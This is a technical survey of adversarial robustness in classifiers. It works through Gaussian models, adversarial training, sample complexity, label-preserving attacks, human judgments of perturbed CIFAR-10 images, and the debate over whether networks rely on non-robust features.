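Theorem 2.2 of Tsipras and colleagues shows that ordinary training of a support vector machine gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy when η is at least 4/√d, ε is at least 2η, and p, the probability that the strong feature is right, is at most 0.975. The theorem also shows that, under the same conditions on η and p, minimising the expected loss under attack gives clean and robust accuracy of exactly p for any ε below 1. With p = 0.95, switching from ordinary training to this objective lowers clean accuracy by at least 4 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by at least 94 points. They chose the hinge loss and the limit of 0.975 for convenience, and say that the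 proof adapts easily to logistic regression.

For a linear classifier, adversarial training needs no search for attacks. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so a loss ℓ(m) that decreases with the margin becomes

ℓ( m − ε‖w‖₁ ).

This form shows why the weak features drop out when ε exceeds η. A positive weight w_j on a weak feature adds w_j(y·x_j − ε) to the attacked margin. The average of this term is w_j(η − ε), which is negative, and the rest is noise independent of the other features. Extra noise can't lower the expected value of a convex loss, so setting w_j to zero never increases the expected loss. The argument holds for any noise distribution, as long as the features are independent and the loss is convex and decreasing.

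### How this differs from an L1 penalty

An ordinary L1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss. With the hinge loss, the two objectives are identical for λ = ε as long as every attacked margin is below 1. Once an input's attacked margin passes 1, its loss is zero and it no longer shrinks the weights, while the L1 penalty still applies in full however large the margins become.

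Adversarial training drops a weak feature when η is at most the attacker's budget ε, whereas an L1 penalty of strength λ drops it when qη ≤ λ, where q is the share of inputs that still have a positive hinge loss. In the running example, λ = 0.06 is enough to remove all the weak features, because q is then about 20% and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The resulting classifier is the same one that adversarial training finds at any ε from 0.3 up to 1. However, the right λ can't be worked out from the attacker's budget alone, because q depends on the data and on the classifier itself.

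### When a convex loss finds the best weights

For Gaussian data, adversarial training gets all the weights right, not just the zeros. The attacked margin is normal with mean a = w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ_w, so the expected loss depends on the weights only through a and σ_w. For a fixed σ_w, the expected value of a decreasing loss falls as a grows. The weights that minimise it therefore have the largest a possible for their σ_w, and so the largest R = a/σ_w. When the noise is independent, soft thresholding gives these weights.

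The argument assumes two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, and the same limit on perturbation size in training as in the attack. It also assumes that the training loss has a minimum at finite, nonzero weights. Convex losses with a negative slope at zero, such as the hinge and logistic losses, have such a minimum whenever some classifier keeps a positive average margin under attack. Adding a penalty on the squared weights changes the result if the features have unequal noise.

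On other data, the shape of the margin's distribution can vary with the weights, so the argument fails. Dobriban and colleagues note that convex losses don't in general lead to the lowest robust error, and that their positive results need stronger conditions than convexity.

### Alternating between attack and training

Deep networks have no formula for the worst perturbation, so adversarial training alternates between computing attacks on the current model and updating the model on the attacked inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this procedure can fail even for a linear classifier if each update fits the attacked inputs completely.

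In the running example, the standard classifier has a weight of 4 on the strong feature and 0.3 on each weak one. The attack at ε = 0.6 moves the strong mean from 1 to 0.4 and the weak means from 0.3 to −0.3. A full refit on the attacked inputs divides each new mean by the feature's variance, which gives weights of 1.6 and −0.3. The weak weights change sign because the attack changed the sign of the weak means.

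The next attack pushes the weak features in the opposite direction, since their weights are now negative. Their means rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the refit gives weights of 1.6 and 0.9. The following attack moves the weak means back to −0.3, and the weights return to 1.6 and −0.3. From then on, training alternates between these two classifiers.

| Refit | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.6 |
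|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.3 | 0.016% | 98.0% |
| 1, 3, 5, … | 1.6 | −0.3 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 2, 4, 6, … | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.08% | 99.8% |

Each refit has very low error on the inputs it was fitted to. The first has an error of only 0.1% on the attacked data, but the attack changes when the weights change. Even starting from the strong-feature classifier doesn't help. An attacker gains nothing by moving features with zero weight, so if it leaves them unchanged, the weak features still have means of 0.3 in the data for the next refit, which gives them weight again.

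Balcan and colleagues prove that, for any independent features with opposite means in the two classes, every non-robust feature's weight either flips sign in this way or goes to zero. Flipping weights could still converge by shrinking towards zero, but Balcan and colleagues rule this out when the strong feature is binary, ε is more than twice each weak mean, the variances are bounded, and both the number of weak features and the penalty on squared weights are large enough.

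Balcan and colleagues prove that the game between attacker and learner has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They also prove that the learner's weights are the same in every equilibrium and are zero on every non-robust feature. The equilibrium attack is the one from the optimality proof in the last section, which moves each weak mean only as far as zero. The alternating procedure never reaches this attack because it uses the full budget on every feature with a nonzero weight.

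Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss avoids the problem. Balcan and colleagues tested both methods on data with 2,000 weak features and one feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The alternating method reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the substituted loss reached 70% on both. In a second test, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s at ε = 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% for the alternating method and 80% for the substituted loss.

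The alternating method took five gradient steps per attack in that test. With one step per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. At the current weights, the loss on the attacked inputs has the same gradient as the worst-case loss, so one small step reduces the worst-case loss. More steps against the same attack can push a weight past zero, where that attack is no longer the worst one. The failure therefore shows the risk of fitting each round of attacks too closely, and is not an objection to adversarial training as people usually run it.

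### Learning from a limited sample

Suppose a learner has n training inputs from the running example and knows the noise levels. It estimates each class mean by averaging y·x over the sample. For standard training it divides the estimates by the variances, and for adversarial training at ε = 0.6 it soft-thresholds the estimates before dividing.

The estimated mean of each weak feature is normally distributed around 0.3 with standard deviation 1/√n. In a small sample, some of the hundred estimates exceed 0.6 by chance, so the robust learner keeps those features when it should drop them. The table gives typical results.

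| Training inputs n | Clean error, standard training | Weak features kept by adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 17 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.08% | 7 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.03% | usually 0 | 21% |
| Unlimited | 0.016% | 0 | 21.2% |

Ten training inputs are enough to learn a good standard classifier, because errors in a hundred small weights largely cancel when the classifier adds up the features. Under attack, the effects of these errors add up, because each error that puts weight on a weak feature increases the L1 norm, which the attacker exploits.

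Schmidt and colleagues prove that this difference can grow without limit as features are added. In their model, all d features have the same noise σ, and the vector of class means has length √d, so a typical class mean is about 1 in size. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). Their results are:

- A single training input is enough for standard learning. Using y·x as the weight vector gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.
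- The average of n inputs gives a robust error of at most 1%, again with high probability, if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, and below that range one input is enough.
- If the class means are independent standard normal draws and σ equals a constant times d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) when n is at most a constant times ε²√d / log d.

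At a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs somewhere between √d/log d and √d inputs, up to constants, while standard learning needs one.

The √d follows from the formula for the robust error. Averaging n inputs leaves noise of σ/√n in each weight. When this noise is large compared with the class means, the average clean margin is about √(nd)/σ² standard deviations, and the attack reduces it by about 0.8ε√d/σ. The margin stays positive only if n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d in this model, the required n does too.

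For example, with class means of 1, σ = 0.5·d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, one training input gives a clean error below 0.01% whether there are ten thousand features or a hundred million. To get the robust error below 1%, the averaging learner needs 3 inputs for ten thousand features, 15 for a million and 117 for a hundred million. The number of inputs needed for robust learning keeps growing relative to standard learning, but it stays small in absolute terms because standard learning is so easy in this model.

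The lower bound holds for all algorithms because the sample leaves the class means uncertain. After seeing n inputs, the best guess for each class mean has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ². If none of these guesses exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract them all from inputs in one class and add them to inputs in the other. With this one fixed perturbation per class, any algorithm trained on that sample has no evidence left to tell the classes apart and is wrong half the time on average.

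In the example with a hundred million features, this argument guarantees a robust error of at least about 48% with 4 training inputs, but it guarantees almost nothing about the error with 6. The averaging learner needed 117 inputs. The two bounds grow similarly with d, but their values in this example are far apart.

Schmidt and colleagues average over random class means. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* instead considers the hardest class means and proves matching upper and lower bounds that depend on how well separated the classes remain under attack. An efficient learning method achieves these bounds.

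The need for more data also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model whose features take two values, as in Nakkiran's example. Linear classifiers again need many more inputs to become robust. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values, weights learned from a single training input give a robust error of at most 1% for any ε below 1.

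Not all of the extra inputs need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into one part that measures ordinary accuracy and another that measures how often a perturbation changes the classifier's answer. A learner can measure the second part on unlabelled inputs. Zhai and colleagues find that with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning can be almost as easy as standard learning.

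### When more data widens the gap

In the running example at ε = 0.6, more data widens the gap in clean accuracy between the adversarially trained classifier and the standard one. With 25 training inputs, their clean errors are about 1.9% and 0.08%. With unlimited data, they are 2.3% and 0.016%. The adversarially trained classifier's clean error rises because, with 25 inputs, it mistakenly keeps seven weak features that help on clean inputs, and with more data it drops them. Its robust error, which adversarial training is meant to reduce, falls from 29% to 21%.

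*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this kind for independent Gaussian features. It uses the loss −m, which rewards large margins, and caps the absolute value of every weight at W. The standard learner then gives each feature a weight of W or −W, according to the sign of its estimated mean. The robust learner does the same if the absolute value of the estimate is larger than ε, and otherwise gives the feature no weight.

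The gap in their theorem is the difference between the two learners' average clean margins. If ε is larger than every class mean, the gap grows with each added training input. If ε is smaller than every nonzero class mean, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. In the running example at ε = 0.2, the gap for a weak feature grows until there are about 44 training inputs.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use the same loss to study the robust classifier's clean performance on its own. More data always improves that performance when ε is small, but eventually makes it worse when ε exceeds every class mean. They also claim that when ε is just below the class means, performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as the data grows.

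That last claim doesn't follow from their definitions. If ε is below a feature's class mean, more data makes the estimate more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the average clean margin can only rise. Chen and colleagues' limit for the gap at large ε is also twice what their definitions imply. Both discrepancies would arise if the proofs gave a feature with a small estimate a full weight of the wrong sign instead of zero. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion that the gap can keep growing.

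A more general limitation is that an average margin is not an error rate, and the loss −m ignores noise altogether. Min and colleagues partly address this by proving that, in a simple two-dimensional problem with large perturbations, more data always increases the actual clean error. They also found cases in which more data hurt adversarially trained support vector machines. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image networks, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce and reduced it when data were plentiful.

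### When the sample and the number of features grow together

Bounds such as those of Schmidt and colleagues contain unspecified constants. Exact asymptotics avoid these constants by letting n and d grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/d and calculating the limit of the error itself.

The averaging learner is simple enough to show how this works. Suppose that each of d features has unit noise and a class mean of c/√d, and that the budget is k/√d, the scaling under which the attack neither vanishes nor always wins. The robust error depends on the weights through three numbers, w·μ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁. Each is built from a sum over many features, so the randomness of the training sample averages out as d grows, and the robust error approaches

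Φ( (k·E|c + z/√α| − c²) / √(c² + 1/α) ),

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes its average. With c = 3 and k = 1, the robust error is 2.3% with unlimited data, 2.9% with one input per feature and 10.7% with one input for every ten features.

A classifier trained with the hinge or logistic loss has no such simple formula for its weights, but its robust error still depends on the same three numbers. Theorists look for equations that determine the limits of these numbers. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses tools from probability, statistical physics and random matrix theory to derive exact asymptotics for adversarial training. It cites evidence that simple input models often match real datasets in this setting, because in high dimensions the error can depend little on the inputs' exact distribution. For linear regression, Min and colleagues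 credit Javanmard and colleagues with a precise account of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

An L-infinity attack of size ε lowers a linear classifier's margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, so an L1 penalty is the natural one to add when data are scarce. For the soft-thresholding learner, adding λ‖w‖₁ raises the threshold from ε to ε + λ. With 25 training inputs from the running example, λ = 0.2 removes almost all the weak features that would otherwise survive by chance. The robust error at ε = 0.6 falls from 29% to about 22%, close to the best possible 21.2%. A penalty on the squared weights wouldn't remove these features, because it shrinks weights without setting any of them to zero. Too large an L1 penalty would remove the strong feature as well.

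### Learning a new task from clean examples

All the learners so far need to be adversarially trained again for each task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, from October 2026, studies whether a single model can learn robustness once and apply it to tasks it hasn't seen.

The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Its attention layers omit the usual nonlinear step. It receives N labelled clean inputs and one unlabelled input that an attacker may have changed, and it predicts the missing label. Its parameters stay fixed, so it has to learn each task from the labelled inputs, which is called in-context learning.

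Every task is a two-class Gaussian problem with the same class means and covariance matrix, except that they are rotated in a different random direction for each task. The attacker may change the unlabelled input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε√d, where d is the total number of features. This limit must be less than the length of the class mean vector.

The main theorem concerns a model that minimises the adversarial loss over T training tasks, using a smooth, decreasing convex loss such as the logistic loss. On any task of this kind, the model's robust error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by an amount of order

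1/√T + 1/N,

with high probability. The number of layers must be at least r, the number of different noise variances among the directions in which the class mean is nonzero. The running example has two, 0.25 for the strong feature and 1 for the weak ones, so two layers would be enough.

Even with unlimited tasks and examples, standard training leaves the robust error above the optimum by a fixed amount whenever r is at least 2 and ε is above zero. For the Euclidean attack of length 1.7 on the running example in the last section, that amount would be 4.6 percentage points.

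The model also needs more labelled inputs in its prompt to predict robustly. One labelled input is enough to bring its clean error within a fixed distance of the best possible, but getting that close for robust error takes on the order of √d labelled inputs. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth, up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem doesn't extend directly to L-infinity attacks. Rotating a perturbation preserves its Euclidean length but can change its largest coordinate, so under an L-infinity budget one task's best classifier would not simply be a rotated copy of another's. The theorem's optimal weights also come from the earlier rule for Euclidean attacks, which never drops a feature, rather than from soft thresholding.

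## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The robust error counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even when the perturbation has made the wrong label the more likely one. In the running example, the most accurate classifier always gives the more likely label, and an attack with ε = 0.6 makes it wrong on 98% of inputs. After the attack, those inputs more probably belong to the other class, because at ε = 2η their weak features look just like the other class's unattacked weak features.

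In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro assume that the true label depends on a linear score w\*·x. They allow only perturbations δ that leave this score unchanged, which means w\*·δ = 0. They call an attack consistent if it meets this condition and changes the classifier's answer. We call such an attack label-preserving.

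### How far a label-preserving attack can move the score

If w\*·δ = 0, we can subtract any multiple of w\* from the classifier's weights without changing the effect of the attack:

w·δ = (w − νw\*)·δ for every number ν.

The right-hand side can't exceed ε‖w − νw\*‖₁ in size. This holds for every ν, so the smallest of these values limits the attack. Let

D = min over ν of ‖w − νw\*‖₁,

which is the L1 distance from w to the line through w\*. A standard duality argument shows that some allowed perturbation reaches the limit. A label-preserving attack on an input x therefore exists exactly when

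εD ≥ |w·x|.

This condition is the same as the unrestricted one, except that D replaces ‖w‖₁. D is never larger than ‖w‖₁, because ν = 0 is one of the choices.

The earlier classifier has weights 3, −1 and 0.5. Suppose the true weights are 2, −1 and 0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 wants to lower the classifier's score for an input from the +1 class without changing the true score. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the true score by 0.2, so the attacker must also lower the second feature by 0.2 to restore it. These changes lower the classifier's score by 0.1. The third feature doesn't affect the true score, so the attacker can lower it by the full 0.2, which lowers the classifier's score by another 0.1. The total reduction is 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the unrestricted attack. The formula gives the same result. Setting ν = 1.5 leaves weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so D = 1 and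 the reduction is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

For a Euclidean budget, the corresponding distance is the length of the part of w perpendicular to w\*. For an L-infinity budget, the L1 norm of that perpendicular part, which is 1.1 in the example, is only an upper bound on D.

D is zero only if w is a multiple of w\*, and then no label-preserving attack exists at any budget. A learner usually can't find such a w. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that if the true weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimate from a number of inputs proportional to d stays somewhat misaligned with them. If the true weights are discrete or sparse, a learner with enough data may recover them exactly. Otherwise, the learner can still reduce D with an L1 penalty, which shrinks ‖w‖₁, an upper bound on D.

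### One Gaussian cloud instead of two

For inputs drawn from N(0, Σ), the probability that a label-preserving attack exists is

2Φ( εD / √(wᵀΣw) ) − 1.

This differs from the robust-error formula because the data come from a different model. Vilucchio and colleagues draw all the points from a single cloud centred on the origin, rather than one cloud per class, and label them with a linear rule. In the noiseless version, the label is the sign of w\*·x.

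A single cloud has no gap between the classes, and the classifier's scores are densest at its boundary. An attack that shifts scores by a tenth of their standard deviation changes 8% of the answers. The strong-feature classifier in the running example has an average margin of two standard deviations, so the same shift adds only 0.6 percentage points to its error. The formula for one cloud also counts every changed answer, including those that go from wrong to right.

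The limit εD holds for any distribution of inputs, so we can put it into the two-class formula:

robust error under label-preserving attack = Φ( (εD − w·μ) / σ_w ).

### Three measures of error

Vilucchio and colleagues compare the ordinary robust error with two new measures. The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before such an attack and wrong after it. For any classifier and budget,

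0 ≤ consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error.

Like the ordinary robust error, the consistent one is the clean error plus its boundary error.

Requiring attacks to leave the true label unchanged has the same effect as reducing the attacker's budget. If ρ = D/‖w‖₁, the consistent robust error at ε equals the ordinary robust error at ρε. For a single Gaussian cloud with noiseless labels, the paper proves that the consistent robust error is at least ρ times the ordinary one, so halving the budget at most halves the error. This bound doesn't hold for two classes, where the error can fall by a much larger factor than the budget.

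### The running example with a fixed truth

Suppose that only the strong feature determines the true label, so w\* has a single nonzero entry. The attacker must then leave the strong feature unchanged. With the L1 norm of the weights fixed at 1, D equals the weak share s, and the attack lowers every margin by sε. The reduction therefore depends on how much the classifier relies on weak features, whereas the unrestricted attack lowers every classifier's margins by the same ε.

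The table gives the results at ε = 0.6.

| Weak share s | Robust error, any attack | Robust error, label-preserving | Attack success rate, label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 27.5% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.75 | 80.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| 30/34 ≈ 0.88 | 98.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Under this restriction, attacks can't change the strong-feature classifier's predictions, so its remaining 2.3% error is its error on clean data. At s = 0.5, the restriction halves how far the attacker can shift the classifier's score but removes four fifths of the errors. The classifier that is most accurate on clean data barely benefits, because most of its weight is on the weak features.

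To find the most robust classifier under these attacks, we shrink only the weak means by ε. The weak features still drop out once ε reaches η, so at ε = 0.6 the classifier again uses only the strong feature. At ε = 0.2, the strong feature has a weight of 4 and each weak feature has a weight of 0.1. The weak share is then 0.71 and the robust error is 1.3%, compared with 3.0% for the best classifier under unrestricted attack.

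### What counts as the true score

These results depend on the choice of w\*. In the two-class model, the odds that an input belongs to the +1 class depend on all the features, with the strong feature and each weak feature weighted in the proportion 4 to 0.3. If we use these weights to define the true label, the ranking changes completely. The most accurate classifier has the same weights, so D is zero and its error stays at 0.016% at any budget. Requiring the true label to stay the same does not reduce the strong-feature classifier's robust error, which is still 21.2% at ε = 0.6, because the attacker can lower the strong feature by 0.6 and raise each weak feature by 0.08 to keep the odds unchanged. The classifier that uses only the weak features has an error of 1.4%.

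The same classifier, with s = 30/34, has an error of 91.7% under one definition of the true label and 0.016% under the other. The first definition suits a task where the weak features just happen to accompany the label, and the second suits one where the features are the only evidence of the label. The algebra works for both definitions, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the task.

The attacker must also keep the true score exactly the same, which is stricter than preserving the label, because a noiseless label changes only if the score changes sign. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measures as lower bounds on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, with the ordinary robust error as the upper bound.

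The two bounds can differ widely. Suppose the strong feature again determines the true label, but the attacker only has to preserve its sign. Against every classifier in the table with a positive weak share, the robust error is then within 0.1 percentage points of its value under the unrestricted attack. The attacker moves the strong feature towards zero, stopping just short of it if necessary, and uses the weak features to push the score to the wrong side. At s = 0.5 the robust error is about 42%, compared with 8.5% when the strong feature can't move at all. Only the classifier with s = 0 keeps its error of 2.3%. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest allowing small changes in the true score as a natural extension.

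### More data and more parameters

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate how these errors depend on training, in the limit where the numbers of inputs and features grow together. More data reduces all three measures. The consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one, because the learned weights turn towards w\*.

They then study overparameterisation, which means using more parameters than the task needs. In their model, the label depends on d hidden variables, but the learner sees p features instead. When p is larger than d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the rest are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden variables, and the changes pass through to the features. Earlier theory shows that training a linear classifier on such data behaves like training a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays fixed.

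When the penalty and the training budget are tuned for the best result, the consistent robust error falls as p grows relative to the number of training inputs, while the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stay level or rise slightly. The consistent robust error falls because extra parameters reduce the clean error by more than they increase the consistent boundary error. A more accurate classifier also gives the attacker more correct answers to flip, so the boundary error can rise even if each correct answer is no easier to flip.

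A two-layer network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same kind of data with p between 1,000 and 16,000, showed the same pattern. Vilucchio and colleagues also tried images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and of sandals and ankle boots. To get a known true score, they trained a linear classifier on transformed images and treated its output as the truth. The consistent boundary error rose with overparameterisation, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

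They also predict that both consistent measures eventually reverse direction when p becomes extremely large. This is doubtful. Their expansion implies that the clean error approaches one half, the rate for random guessing. But a logistic classifier with a heavy penalty has weights proportional to the sum of y·x over the training inputs, and its error can be calculated directly. The noise in each feature has variance 1/p, so its effect on this classifier vanishes as p grows. With two training inputs per hidden variable, the clean error approaches about 23%.

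### Images that people also misread

Nobody can write down w\* for photographs, so benchmarks rely on the assumption that a small enough perturbation never changes what a picture shows. The usual L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". Their best adversarially trained network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. The three people labelled the original versions afterwards.

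On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 28% of the network's failures. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of the wrong thing. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

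Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. If the people would also have correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs and predict a similar limit, about 90%, for ever larger networks and data sets. They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

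The study is small, and its labellers worked on the project. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the original images than on the attacked ones, but they still misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been unclear before the attack. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, since the attacks targeted the network. Still, each labeller did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so the perturbations clearly affected what people saw.

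*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations of limited Euclidean length could shift people's answers towards a chosen category when they were computed on robust networks. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had no such targeted effect.

The running example behaves similarly if the strong feature stands for what people see. At ε = 0.6, all the errors that the unrestricted attack causes in the strong-feature classifier require moving the strong feature, compared with 81% at s = 0.5 and only 6% for the most accurate classifier. As a classifier becomes more robust, a growing share of the remaining successful attacks also change the true label. The ordinary robust error therefore understates the progress of the most robust models.

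More recent evidence is anecdotal. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images and asking them to choose from a short list of classes. Perturbations within 8/255 had caused a defence that Fort helped design, which combines predictions from many layers of a network, to misclassify both images. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Fort selected both images and does not report how many people gave each answer.

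Fort wrote the note mainly to correct an earlier attack on the same defence that had seemed to reduce the defence's accuracy almost to zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and in each one applied its budget to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. When the total change was kept within the budget, a stronger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

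## Do deep networks rely on non-robust features?

The most accurate classifier in the running example is fragile because most of its weight lies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image networks are fragile for the same reason. They argue that photographs contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice, and that networks learn them in ordinary training. An attack changes these patterns, and the network responds to the changed patterns as it was trained to.

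The rival explanation is that attacks exploit quirks of a particular network that are unrelated to the classes. Each explanation could be true of some attacks, and both could be true of the same attack.

### Weights on weakly correlated pixels

A linear image classifier has one weight per pixel, so we can see which features it uses. For their classifiers of handwritten 5s and 7s, Tsipras and colleagues compared the size of each pixel's weight with the absolute value of the average of y·x for that pixel. This average corresponds to the class mean in the Gaussian model.

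Ordinary training put weight even on very weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation, as soft thresholding predicts.

Some of the weak correlations may be due to chance. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N, and Tsipras and colleagues note that ordinary training would give weight to such chance correlations. The weights alone therefore don't show which pixels really predict the digit and which only happened to correlate with it in the training set.

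A deep network computes its features from many pixels at once, so researchers cannot identify them this way. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed the training data and observed what new networks learned from it.

### A training set built from robust features

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a standard image network. All the attacks limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, usually to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size, spread equally over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each by about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

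To build a "robust" training set, they started with an adversarially trained network and treated the values in its last layer before the output as its features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until these values matched those of the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network ignores should still come mostly from the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label.

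In the running example, the equivalent is to replace each input's weak features with those of a randomly chosen input. The weak features would then be unrelated to the label, and ordinary training would produce the strong-feature classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on the robust images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set of images from the features of an ordinarily trained network.

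| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ε₂ = 0.25 | Accuracy, ε₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data favour the right features, so the training method isn't the only cause of the vulnerability. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one that supplied its features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to overfitting and partly to differences between the robust images and ordinary ones. At ε₂ = 0.25, a network trained this way was 77% accurate on its robust training images, 62% on new robust images and 48% on ordinary test images.

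### Learning from wrong labels

Their second experiment kept only the non-robust features. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that the target for every dog was "frog". They perturbed the image to make an ordinarily trained network choose the target class, then relabelled the image as that class. A person would see an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "frog".

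A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images when the targets were random, and 43.7% when they were the next class on the list. Guessing would give 10%. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

In the running example, a classifier trained on wrong labels can still classify clean inputs correctly. Suppose we attack every input with ε = 0.6 and give it the opposite label. Relative to the new label, the attack moves the strong feature's mean from −1 to −0.4 and each weak feature's mean from −0.3 to 0.3, its value in clean data. Dividing the means by the variances gives a weight of −1.6 for the strong feature and 0.3 for each weak one. The strong feature's weight has the wrong sign, but the hundred weak features outweigh it, and the classifier is right on 99.1% of clean inputs.

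In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue against the view that adversarial examples are only accidents. They reason that if the perturbations had nothing to do with the classes, the new network could have learned only to label dogs as frogs.

Another control supports it. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool, the new network did learn to call dogs frogs. With next-class targets, its predictions matched the true labels on 5.8% of the test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. With perturbations from the ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

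Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He found that, with random targets, these could account for at least 23.5% out of the 88% accuracy. The same happens in the running example, where the attack moves the strong feature 0.6 towards the target along with the weak ones. If the target is random, it is unrelated to the strong feature before the attack, so the shift makes that feature predictive of the target. If the target is always the opposite class, the shift is too small to overcome the strong feature's original mean of −1. The next-class experiment is therefore the better test, and Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report no evidence of leakage there.

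*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn the true classes from a training set of unaltered images that are all mislabelled. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is one case of learning from a model's errors. Those errors can carry information, since a dog that a model mistakes for a cat may well look somewhat like a cat. Learning from wrong labels therefore does not by itself prove that hidden features exist. The next-class experiment is stronger evidence because the visible content of the images points to the wrong answer, and only a faint perturbation points to the right one.

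### A mismatch between the data and the attacker

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed the two-class Gaussian model. Their learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. The attacker moves each input, within a Euclidean budget, to where the learner's estimates make it least probable.

Like Bhagoji and colleagues, they trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the learner's. The attacker's measure here is Euclidean length, while the learner's is relative to the noise in each direction. A short step in a direction with little noise can therefore be large by the learner's measure.

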